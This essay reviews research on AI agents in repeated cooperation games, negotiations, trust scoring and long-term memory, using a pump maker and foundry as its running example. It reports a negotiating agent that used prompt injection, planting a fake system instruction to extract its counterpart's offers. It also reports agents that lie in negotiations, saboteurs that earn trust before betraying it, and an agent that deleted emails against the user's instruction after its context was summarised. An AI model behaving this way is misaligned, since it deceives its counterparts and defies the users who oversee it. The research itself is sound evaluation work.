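In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-off public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when they made it reason in 15 steps. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16. Reasoning reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation from 96 trials to 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 100 to 96. In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents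 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it did not match.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap when seven copies of a model could join a group whose members paid to punish or reward each other. Over 15 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

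Neither study gave the models much reason to invest in a relationship. Li and Shirado told them only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would repeat. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the players' labels every round, so no player could build a record with another. For a player that cares only about its own points, defecting is the correct choice in a one-off dilemma, and a model that reasons is more likely to find it.

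The gap seems to have closed in at least one newer model. Under repetition in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with written reasoning and 0.65 without it. Both versions mostly defected when there was no arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on earlier models' reasoning.

The content of the reasoning matters too. In the game where written reasoning reduced cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 past rounds in view cooperated every time without it but only 6.9% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. In the public goods game with 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of what its partner does.

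### How much newer models differ

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. A routine model upgrade at the foundry could therefore change how its agent treats the pump maker, even if nobody intended it.

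Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. The pump maker would have more reason to worry about the final months of the five-year agreement if the foundry used a Gemini agent than if it used a Claude agent.

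Both companies' models rarely forgave. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 4.5% of the rounds after the other player defected, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. Both rates are far below the one in three that was safe in the earlier calculation, so agents like these could turn one misdirected payment into a long dispute. The rates may exaggerate the problem because they include games against programs that always defect, where forgiving is pointless. Affonso also tested the largest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, only against programs with fixed strategies and only once per condition.

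### The case against testing with classical games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to doubt that cooperation in these games will carry over to real dealings. The games are famous, so models' training data probably describes them. Small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Finally, a model may look cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals.

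CoopEval best addresses the concern that models may seem cooperative only because they play badly. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o cooperated most when there was no arrangement to encourage it, but earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts. It sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so much of its apparent goodwill was probably poor strategy. When the newer models cooperated, they mostly gave their own payoff as a reason.

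The researchers had less success in disguising the games. They left out the names and called the actions A0 and A1, but in a sample of its reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash still identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The models also did best in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because it is simple or appears often in training data. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, but the models could have learned to play this well from decades of published work on such tournaments.

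*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a follow-up to CoopEval, gives the critics more support. Researchers told models how similar their partner was to them. Some models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. According to Tewolde, cooperation generally rose with the score, and it mattered little whether the score came from meaningful or random tests. The foundry's agent might therefore get better treatment just by mentioning that it runs on the same model as the pump maker's agent.

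The Cooperative AI Foundation would rather test separate properties in many different tasks, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment when it would gain by breaking it. Researchers could then use whole games to check predictions based on those properties. This approach would make it harder for a model to recognise the test and would show more clearly why an agent cooperated.

### When few terms can be written in advance

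CoopEval's contracts attach a payment to every possible action, and the software detects each action and collects every payment. The pump maker can come close to this for delivery dates and quantities, but not for everything else that matters over five years.

AI agents can draft contracts quickly, but the companies would still do better to agree in the first year on who decides in a shortage than to write the missing terms when one arises. Once castings are scarce, the foundry can already get a premium from a rival buyer and will want more money to sign. A mediator with access to both companies' stock and order figures could divide the castings, so neither side would have to predict the shortage. CoopEval's mediators were much simpler, since they followed a fixed rule that depended only on how many players had delegated.

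For everything else, the pump maker has to rely on the value of future business. The scores of 0.77 and 0.89 suggest that current models can respond to the prospect of future business when they deal with one partner. But a relationship in CoopEval lasts only five rounds on average, since the chance of another round is 80%, and no agent has to interpret an old promise to know whether a move was a defection.

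CoopEval also tested each arrangement separately, whereas the pump maker and the foundry have both an incomplete contract and the prospect of future business. Poppo and Zenger's survey suggests that the two support each other, but in Baker and colleagues' model a contract could weaken informal promises by improving what each side falls back on if a promise is broken. A repeated game with a contract that covers deliveries but not shortages would test which effect is stronger among AI agents.

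## Negotiation experiments, from one deal to the same parties again

In most of the games above, a player only had to decide whether to cooperate. Negotiators also have to find terms, argue for them and work out what the other side wants. Researchers have mostly tested AI negotiators on single deals between parties who never meet again, but a few recent experiments have the same agents negotiate repeatedly.

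### A competition between AI negotiators

In the largest study of single deals, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) asked 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so that differences in results would come mainly from the instructions. The 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations.

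In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. The researchers scored how much value an agent got for itself, how much the two sides created together, how the counterpart rated the experience, and how few messages the agent needed. The experience ratings came from AI counterparts and correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58, where 1 is a perfect match).

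The researchers also had a language model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Warm agents earned fewer points per deal than cold agents, but they earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but more often failed to reach one.

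The advantage of warmth depends on how readily counterparts walk away. In an invented example, a warm agent that closes 95% of its deals at an average gain of 45 points earns about 42.8 points per negotiation, while a colder one that closes 75% at 55 points earns about 41.3. Liang and Xu's agents almost always reached agreement, so warmth could add few deals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents and likewise found that leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much of the gain they captured. If the foundry's agent runs on such a model, the pump maker may get little from a warm tone in any single January negotiation.

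A warm tone could still help over five January negotiations, since people who left one negotiation satisfied did better in the next. The competition cannot test this because no agent met the same counterpart again with any memory of their last meeting. It also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written instructions that were better in other ways.

### Tactics that work only on machines

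Some entries relied on weaknesses that human negotiators don't have. One agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which hides a command in a message so that the model receiving it obeys. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It then used the answer to push for the final offer. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12%.

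If the pump maker's agent used such a trick in January, the message would stay in the foundry's records for years, and the foundry might reasonably treat it as fraud.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by listing its objectives, how much each issue mattered and the point at which it would walk away, and it hid these notes from its counterpart. Human negotiators know this method well but rarely have time to apply it fully, while NegoMate did so before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. An agent in a supply relationship would have the same advantage, and could also reread records of the past year's deliveries and promises before every January meeting.

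### AI agents against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with trained people by having students at an American business school negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, bargaining only over the price for at most six rounds. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the available gain on average and the students got 39.7%. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its lead may have come from that role.

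In the other exercise, a recruiter and a candidate settled seven terms of a job offer. The students had just received coaching on deals of this kind, and each side played both roles. Across 40 deals, the students got 53.8% of the gain, which did not differ significantly from an even split.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much two negotiators of the same kind could gain together in a similar job negotiation. On average, pairs of students reached 87% of the possible joint gain, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. Claude's figure rose to 90% when the researchers added a module to track what the counterpart seemed to want and another to plan the next round. So the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

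Other comparisons with people are less favourable. *LLM Rationalis?* found that four leading models opened near the extremes of the possible range whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation and the counterpart. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people in multiplayer bargaining games and found that the two groups reached similar total gains by different strategies. Whether an AI agent negotiates better than a person seems to depend on the task.

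The agents in *PieArena* also lied often when they negotiated with each other. The estimated lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in negotiations over price alone, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Agents that lied more than their counterpart tended to get a slightly larger share. The share tended to be smaller for agents whose conduct in the transcripts was judged likely to earn them a better reputation. Later counterparts never saw these reputation scores, so a low score did not hurt an agent in later negotiations.

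### What a single deal leaves untested

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that existing negotiation benchmarks usually evaluate one session at a time. Of the eight abilities that the pump maker's relationship with the foundry requires, a single session mainly tests how well an agent judges its counterpart, and only from one conversation. The agent doesn't have to remember anything from last year, keep a promise or deal with someone it has deceived. It also doesn't find out whether it judged the counterpart correctly.

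Even within one conversation, an agent can get a bad result either because it misreads its counterpart or because it reads the counterpart correctly and still makes the wrong offer. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes by replacing the counterpart with a program whose rules they know. They run the same negotiation three times, giving the agent different information each time. In the first run, the agent has to infer the counterpart's price limit, urgency and attitude from the conversation. In the second, it receives the exact probabilities that a perfect reader of the conversation would assign. In the third, it receives the true values. If the agent does better in the second run than in the first, it had been reading the evidence poorly. If it still falls short of the best strategy in the third, it is failing to act on what it knows.

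The same distinction matters more over several years, because an agent may slowly form an accurate view of its counterpart and then not use it.

### Twenty negotiations with a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TASMAN, a setup in which the same five parties negotiate 20 times, each time over a new project. The first project is a permit programme for small roadside freight hubs, and the parties are a delivery company, the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages.

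Every party has private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100 points, and a private walk-away value, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The delivery company's walk-away value is 62 points. Its favourite rule on noise and emissions is worth 44 points and the next best is worth 27. If it accepts the next best rule and gets everything else it wants, it still has 83 points, 21 more than without a deal.

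The parties take turns proposing a complete package, for at most 15 rounds, and the first package to get four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, wins. One party, the aviation board, is a saboteur that wants every negotiation to fail. The researchers set its walk-away value above 100 points, so no package can satisfy it, and instructed it to hide its aim behind plausible objections. It can block a package only if at least one honest party also votes no. In the main version, each negotiation has between eight and ten packages that all four honest parties should prefer to no deal.

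The researchers told two of the honest parties to bargain hard and the other two to be pragmatic. In a second version, with new private scores, only one bargained hard. They ran each series of 20 negotiations ten times, so every percentage below is based on 200 negotiations.

Between negotiations, the agents lost their transcripts. Each kept only a private trust score for every other party, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. An agent could therefore have a trust score of 0.3 for the aviation board but no record of why.

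### Three ways to keep a trust score

One method adapts the beta reputation system, which researchers developed for online trading long before language models. It counts good and bad observations and calculates

trust = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

With no observations, this gives 1/2. Eight good observations and two bad ones give 9/12 = 0.75. The added 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to an extreme on little evidence, so a single good observation gives only 2/3.

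In TASMAN, the language model counts good and bad observations, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. A good observation might be that a party accepted an offer that met its stated conditions. A bad one might be that it demanded an option, got it, and then rejected the package for a new, unexplained reason. Firm bargaining does not count as a bad observation.

Sarker and colleagues changed the plain formula in two ways. First, they scaled the counts so that each negotiation adds one unit of evidence in total, which keeps a negotiation with many observations from outweighing all the others. For example, eight good and two bad observations in the first negotiation count as 0.8 and 0.2 and give a score of 1.8/3 = 0.60. Second, they multiplied all earlier evidence by 0.9 after each negotiation. If a party keeps behaving well 80% of the time, its score rises from 0.60 to about 0.74 after 20 negotiations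 and never passes 0.75.

The other two methods use a moving average. After each negotiation, the agent gives every party a signal from 0 to 1 for its latest conduct and calculates

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × signal.

If an agent starts at 0.5 and gives a signal of 0.2, the new score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41.

Under the rubric method, the agent derives the signal from five measures of obstruction: how often a party voted against a package that failed by one vote, how little support its own proposals received, how often it voted no when few others did, how often its own proposals failed by one vote, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The agent chooses the weight of each measure. Under the free-form method, it also chooses the criteria.

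A score based on a moving average recovers quickly after bad behavior. If a party with a score of 0.8 gets the worst possible signal, 0, in one negotiation, its score drops to 0.56. If it then returns to behavior that earns a signal of 0.8, its score is back at 0.76 after five more negotiations. A lie and an honest failure have the same effect on the score if they produce the same signal, whereas people in earlier experiments never fully regained trust in someone who had deceived them.

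### Finding the saboteur was the easy part

Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both in reasoning mode. They counted the saboteur as found when an honest agent gave it a lower trust score than each of the other three parties, which would happen a quarter of the time if scores were random. In the main version, agents found the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of cases by the fifth negotiation, depending on the model and method.

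No method was best for both models. Over all 20 negotiations, Gemini did best with free-form scores, finding the saboteur 98% of the time, and worst with the rubric, at about 75%. Grok did best with the rubric, at about 96%, and worst with free-form scores, at 75% to 89%. Beta scores came second for both, at about 90% to 95%. That made them the most dependable choice, so a company that expects to change models every year might prefer them.

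Under free-form scoring, agents gave most weight to whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and almost none to whether it obstructed agreement. When they had guidance on using trust, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from its pragmatic agents. In their private notes, hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability. They confused consistency with integrity, which Mayer and colleagues treat as separate.

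Finding the saboteur did not by itself lead to more deals. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement, with a range where the three scoring methods gave different results.

| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance | All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | Random scores, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
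| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% | 49.0% | 55.5% |

Agents that received only their scores and a definition of trust did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. Agents in another condition also received guidance on how to use the scores. For example, it suggested accepting a tolerable package from trusted parties, because they were unlikely to offer much more, and designing packages that could pass without the vote of a party that would never agree. With this guidance, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 points higher than without scores. Gemini's rate rose by at most 16 points when there was one hard bargainer and did not rise significantly when there were two.

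### Whether the scores or the advice made the difference

The guidance contains good tactical advice, so it might have helped even without accurate scores. To check this, Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same guidance but fixed every score at 0.5. Compared with having no scores, agreement fell by 5 points or slightly more in three of the four groups and rose by 3.5 in the fourth. The guidance includes advice about whom to trust, which is of little use when every score is the same.

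Fixed scores might also have made the guidance look pointless to the agents, so the researchers ran another control with random scores, which differed between parties but carried no information. Random scores did not significantly change the agreement rate in any group, though Grok's rate with one hard bargainer was 10 points higher with them than with no scores. Its best rate with real scores was another 13 points higher, a significant difference. Accurate trust scores probably account for much, but perhaps not all, of Grok's 23-point gain.

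The guidance could have helped agents form better scores, or make better use of scores that were already good. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a replay in which new Grok agents with the guidance received the scores that earlier Grok agents had formed without it. Both runs therefore used the same scores and differed only in the instructions on using them.

With one hard bargainer, the replay raised agreement from 35.5% to 66.0% for beta scores, from 37.0% to 65.0% for the rubric and from 45.0% to 61.5% for free-form scores. The average gain was 25.0 percentage points, close to the 25.8 points agents gained when they also formed their own scores under guidance. So the original agents knew well enough whom to trust but failed to act on that knowledge.

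Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between the agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it does reach. Nobody can try every instruction, so the replay gives only a minimum for the gap. With beta scores, 64.5% of the original negotiations failed. Better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47% of those failures, a difference of 30.5 percentage points.

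In this group, Grok's agents did worse with scores alone than with no scores, so part of the replay's gain over scores alone only made up for that loss. Compared with no scores, the replay added 16 to 20.5 points. With two hard bargainers, the replay added 3.5 to 8 points over scores alone, which could be chance. The researchers did not run the replay for Gemini.

### Why agents turned down deals they needed

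In most failed negotiations, an honest party proposed a package that every honest party should have preferred to no deal, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's "no" vote made the hard bargainer's own vote decisive.

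Suppose a hard bargainer would get 62 points without a deal and can have 77 now, but hopes for a package worth 92. If the negotiation ends in either that package or no deal, holding out raises the bargainer's expected score only if the chance of getting the package is above (77 − 62)/(92 − 62), or 50%. The saboteur will vote against every package, so every other honest party has to accept the 92-point one. In groups where about half of all negotiations fail, holding out probably lowers the expected score.

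An agent that understood the saboteur's role could work this out. With guidance, Grok's agents more often argued that the saboteur would keep blocking and that they should settle with the parties they trusted. The share of proposals designed to pass without the saboteur's vote rose from at most 13% without scores to 41–52% with scores and guidance. Gemini ignored its trust scores or set them aside in 74–94% of its deciding rejections, often because its instructions told it to be a hard bargainer.

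The gap is therefore partly a conflict between instructions. The researchers had told hard bargainers to reject packages that barely beat their walk-away value, and to settle only when they had strong evidence that the others would offer no more. The trust scores were such evidence, but without guidance the agents had to work that out themselves. If the pump maker's purchasing manager writes "never accept the first offer" into the agent's instructions, the foundry's excellent record of honesty may have no effect in January. The manager would also have to say how much weight to give a trusted partner's word.

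TASMAN's guidance was written for a group with a saboteur and a vote, and a supply relationship has neither. The pump maker would need its own guidance, perhaps to waive a delivery inspection for a supplier with a good record or to ask for proof when a less trusted one blames a furnace. The experiment suggests that such instructions are worth testing on past cases before anyone relies on the scores.

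### Newer models and other starting points

TASMAN also included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini in reasoning mode, which reached agreement in 94.5% and 95.5% of the main negotiations without any trust scores. The scores had little room to raise these rates, but they did shorten negotiations. With beta scores and guidance, DeepSeek's agents needed 6.0 rounds per deal instead of 7.0. GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement rate overstates its success, because in 14.7% of its agreements a party accepted less than its walk-away value. Without reasoning, that share was 67.8%.

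Given these results, the gap would probably be smaller in the strongest current models, which might work out the voting arithmetic unaided. TASMAN used only small, fast models, and nobody seems to have replicated it with larger ones yet. A stronger saboteur could also make the task harder. Honest agents had more trouble identifying a saboteur that ran on Grok than one that ran on Gemini.

The starting level of trust mattered less than one might expect. When Grok's agents began with trust at 0.1 instead of 0.9, they found the saboteur 14 percentage points more often over the series, but the number of agreements did not clearly change. So a company could begin a new relationship with fairly high trust without losing much, at least where no single deal can ruin the company.

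### Reputation in a game of hidden roles

TASMAN's agents carried forward only numbers. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) let agents keep written memories while they repeatedly played Avalon, a board game about deception. In the five-player version, two players are secretly evil and know each other. The players choose teams for a series of missions, and an evil player on a team can secretly make its mission fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the good side wins unless the evil side correctly names Merlin, a good player who knows which players are evil.

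All agents ran on GPT-5.1 and played 188 games in total. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote a self-assessment and a short observation about each of the other players. In later games, they received their last three self-assessments and the observations they had collected.

In the longest series, five agents played 50 games under fixed names, and reputations soon formed. The agents referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions, for instance to recommend a pair that had played cautiously before. Ellawela counted the praise each player had received by game 20. In the remaining games, the two most-praised players joined 46% more mission teams than the two least-praised. The difference was still 38% when teams they had chosen themselves were excluded.

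This is good evidence that written memories influence whom agents choose as partners, but not that the agents choose well. The game assigns roles at random each time, so a player who was honest in game 20 is no more likely to be honest in game 21. Past games can at most reveal how a player's manner changes when it lies, and one agent warned the others that relying on them "can be a trap". The agents called the same player "straightforward" far more often after games in which it had a good role than after games in which it had an evil one. For the player called Bob, the count was 27 to none. But the agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, so they may have fitted the description to the role.

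TASMAN's saboteur was the same party in all 20 negotiations, so a bad record was always informative. In Avalon, each player's loyalty was randomly reassigned every game. A supply relationship falls between the two. When the foundry's model or manager changes, older evidence should count for less, but it should still count because the foundry is the same company.

Memory may also have helped the good side. Across groups of five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it. This difference could be due to chance.

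### Deceivers who behave well at first

An evil player in Avalon can let early missions succeed, gain the others' trust and sabotage a later mission. Ellawela found this pattern in nine of 12 games in which the agents had a medium or high reasoning budget. It appeared in none of the six comparable games with a low budget, but in about 36% of a larger set of low-budget games. If the true rate were 36%, a batch of six games would have no cases about 7% of the time, so batches this small are weak evidence on their own. It is plausible that agents with larger reasoning budgets do this more often, since giving up an early gain for a later one takes some planning.

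The deceivers in these experiments built trust within a single game. Neither experiment tested an agent that behaves honestly through many negotiations to prepare one large betrayal, which is the danger that matters most over five years. The pump maker could not tell from two years of good deliveries whether the foundry was honest or waiting to exploit a shortage.

A simple score works badly in this case. Suppose the pump maker keeps a plain beta score for the foundry, with one observation a month. After two years with 21 punctual deliveries and three late ones, the score is 22/26, or 0.85. In the third year the foundry breaks its promise and sells the scarce castings to a rival. The score falls only to 22/27, or 0.81, even though this was the only month when keeping the promise would have cost the foundry real money.

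The punctual deliveries are evidence of the foundry's ability rather than its integrity, since it had little to gain by failing. The pump maker could keep a separate score for months in which the foundry stood to profit from a breach. If the furnace story was true, that score would still have been 0.5 when the shortage began, and the sale to the rival would bring it down to 1/3. The pump maker would then have known before the shortage that it had no evidence of whether the foundry would keep its word when it could profit from a breach, and could have asked for a deposit while castings were still plentiful.

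Neither score would contain the promise itself, so the pump maker's agent would still need the email in which the foundry made it.

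## Tests of memory and steadiness over long interactions

The foundry made its promise in an email from the second year. Suppose an even older email matters too. In the first year, the foundry's agent ended a message about pallet sizes by saying that its company wouldn't insist on "the floor", meaning the contract's minimum volume, as long as it got six months' notice. Nobody replied. In the fourth year, the new purchasing manager wants to move half the orders to a second supplier, and that sentence could save the pump maker a large penalty. By then, the correspondence no longer fits into the agent's context window.

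### Four ways to shorten a history

The simplest method is to keep the latest messages and drop the rest. The foundry's concession would disappear within months, and the agent would not know to look for it.

Summarising, or compaction, keeps something from every period, and each new summary covers the previous one plus whatever has happened since. This is risky because, as *KVMem* (2026) explains, two different histories can lead to the same summary, and a model given only the summary cannot distinguish them. For example, "Year one: pallet size agreed, deliveries on time" could describe a year with or without the concession. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary restates events in another voice, which can make an open point look settled. If each monthly summary independently had a 95% chance of keeping the concession, the concession would have about a 16% chance (0.95³⁶) of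 surviving three years. At 99% per summary, the chance would be about 70%.

A third method stores every message and searches for the relevant ones, by words or by meaning, when a task comes up. The concession stays on record, but the agent has to think to search for it, and a word search for "minimum volume" would miss an email that calls it "the floor".

With curated notes, a model records facts as they arrive and overwrites them when they change. A note that the foundry had waived the minimum volume would be easy to find in the fourth year, but the model has to recognise in the first year that an aside about "the floor" is worth noting. How well notes replace the full history also depends on the type of work. In *FlexA-Mem* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 94.0% of tasks in simulated apps with a small curated memory and 94.6% with the full history. On programming tasks with Claude Haiku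 4.5, no method with a limited memory performed nearly as well as the full history.

### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything while it could see the whole conversation. After the software replaced the conversation with a summary and the user wrote something like "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary no longer contained the instruction to wait. Repeating that instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

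In larger tests, the methods that Wang and colleagues compared kept only 17% of such instructions on average. These tests were harsh because each instruction appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, much of it stitched together from unrelated conversations. But the foundry's aside about "the floor" would be in a similar position.

Stronger models also lose instructions, though some lose far more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the prompt asked for any constraints that should persist. Across the models, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two.

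The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Task scores mostly did not drop, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. The pump maker could likewise be misled by good results, since its agent might place every order on time for years after its summaries dropped a concession or spending limit that existed only in an email.

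Keeping instructions in a separate list helps preserve them. When Wang and colleagues had a model extract the user's standing instructions and attach them to every summary, more than 90% of the instructions survived. A negotiating agent could keep a similar list of promises, concessions and limits.

### Replacing outdated facts

The housings have had a different price every January, so the agent also needs to know which price is current. Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested this in *When Does Memory Help?* with tasks such as paying a refund whose amount the customer and the agent had agreed on in one session and revised in another. Three older models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, always succeeded when they could see all earlier sessions. With search, their success rate ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of task. It was 80% to 100% with summaries that a model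 rewrote after every session, and 70% to 100% with curated facts. On one kind of task, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with search and 100% with either summaries or curated facts.

Search did badly because it returned old and new values together without showing which was current. In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent acted on the correct value in only 30 of the 55 cases where search found it. Summaries did well because each rewrite kept the latest value. But these histories had only four to six sessions, too few to show what dozens of successive summaries would lose.

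One change can also make other facts out of date. If the companies halve the minimum volume, the penalty for ordering too little changes too. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 234 scenarios around such changes, chosen so that shortcuts such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value would fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly when given the whole conversation. It reached 36.3% with a memory that recorded which facts depended on which, marked replaced facts as inactive and flagged everything that might need recalculating. The memory kept the replaced facts, which would help the pump maker in a dispute about an old invoice, since that depends on the old price.

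An agent may know that a fact is outdated and still fail to act on the new one. *STALE* (2026) tested this in 400 scenarios and found that models were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. An agent that would give the right price if asked directly might therefore miss the error in an email from the foundry that begins "Since the price is still $85".

### Who said what, and who may know it

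The pump maker's agent reads messages from salespeople, engineers and other agents, who may disagree. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on long, generated workplace conversations among many people, using questions whose answers could depend on who was asking. The best memory system answered 46.0% correctly, and only 27.1% when a decision had changed. Plain keyword search scored 43.2%, better than most purpose-built memory systems. The benchmark includes only questions that a search-based agent had failed, so everyday performance should be better than these scores.

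Systems did best on questions that the conversations did not answer, correctly admitting the gap over 80% of the time. But an agent can also say it doesn't know too readily. In Tao, Zhong and colleagues' *DyadMem* (2026), every question had an answer, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 42% of the questions when it relied on its own notes. If the pump maker's agent reports no record of a concession, the manager should ask where it looked.

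A note can preserve a statement without correctly recording how much authority its source had. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote pairs of histories in which the same statement came either from the user or from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a tool or the assistant itself. They combined seven ways of writing notes with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a statement more authority than its source had. In the remaining combination, the model left out every such statement.

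Models given notes without sources took unauthorised actions in 50.3% of cases. In a test of the whole process, from writing the note to acting on it, labelling each note with its source cut the rate from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without the labels. For the pump maker, a useful label would show whether a term came from the contract, a manager, the foundry's agent or a suggestion by its own agent.

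The agent must also keep each party's confidential information from the others. If it negotiates with the foundry and a second supplier, neither should learn the other's prices. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test with several users and agents, adding a store shared by all agents raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong party from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memories, the rate was 10.1%. The shared store also helped agents complete more of their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds much more research on how memories leak than on how to enforce limits.

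### From recalling facts to acting on them

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, were long the standard tests of agent memory. They ask questions about past conversations, which average about 16,000 tokens in LoCoMo and range from 115,000 to 1.5 million in LongMemEval. Neither test now separates the best systems well. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports scores of 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore also score about 93.6% if graders followed the key.

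An agent that is asked a direct question also knows that there is something to remember. The pump maker's manager will just say "move half the orders to the new supplier", and the agent has to recall unprompted what the foundry said about the minimum volume. Rathi and colleagues test this harder case with 600 tasks based on several years of simulated messages from three office workers. In one task, a user asks for a small latte without naming a café, and the agent has to recall a preference mentioned in passing months before.

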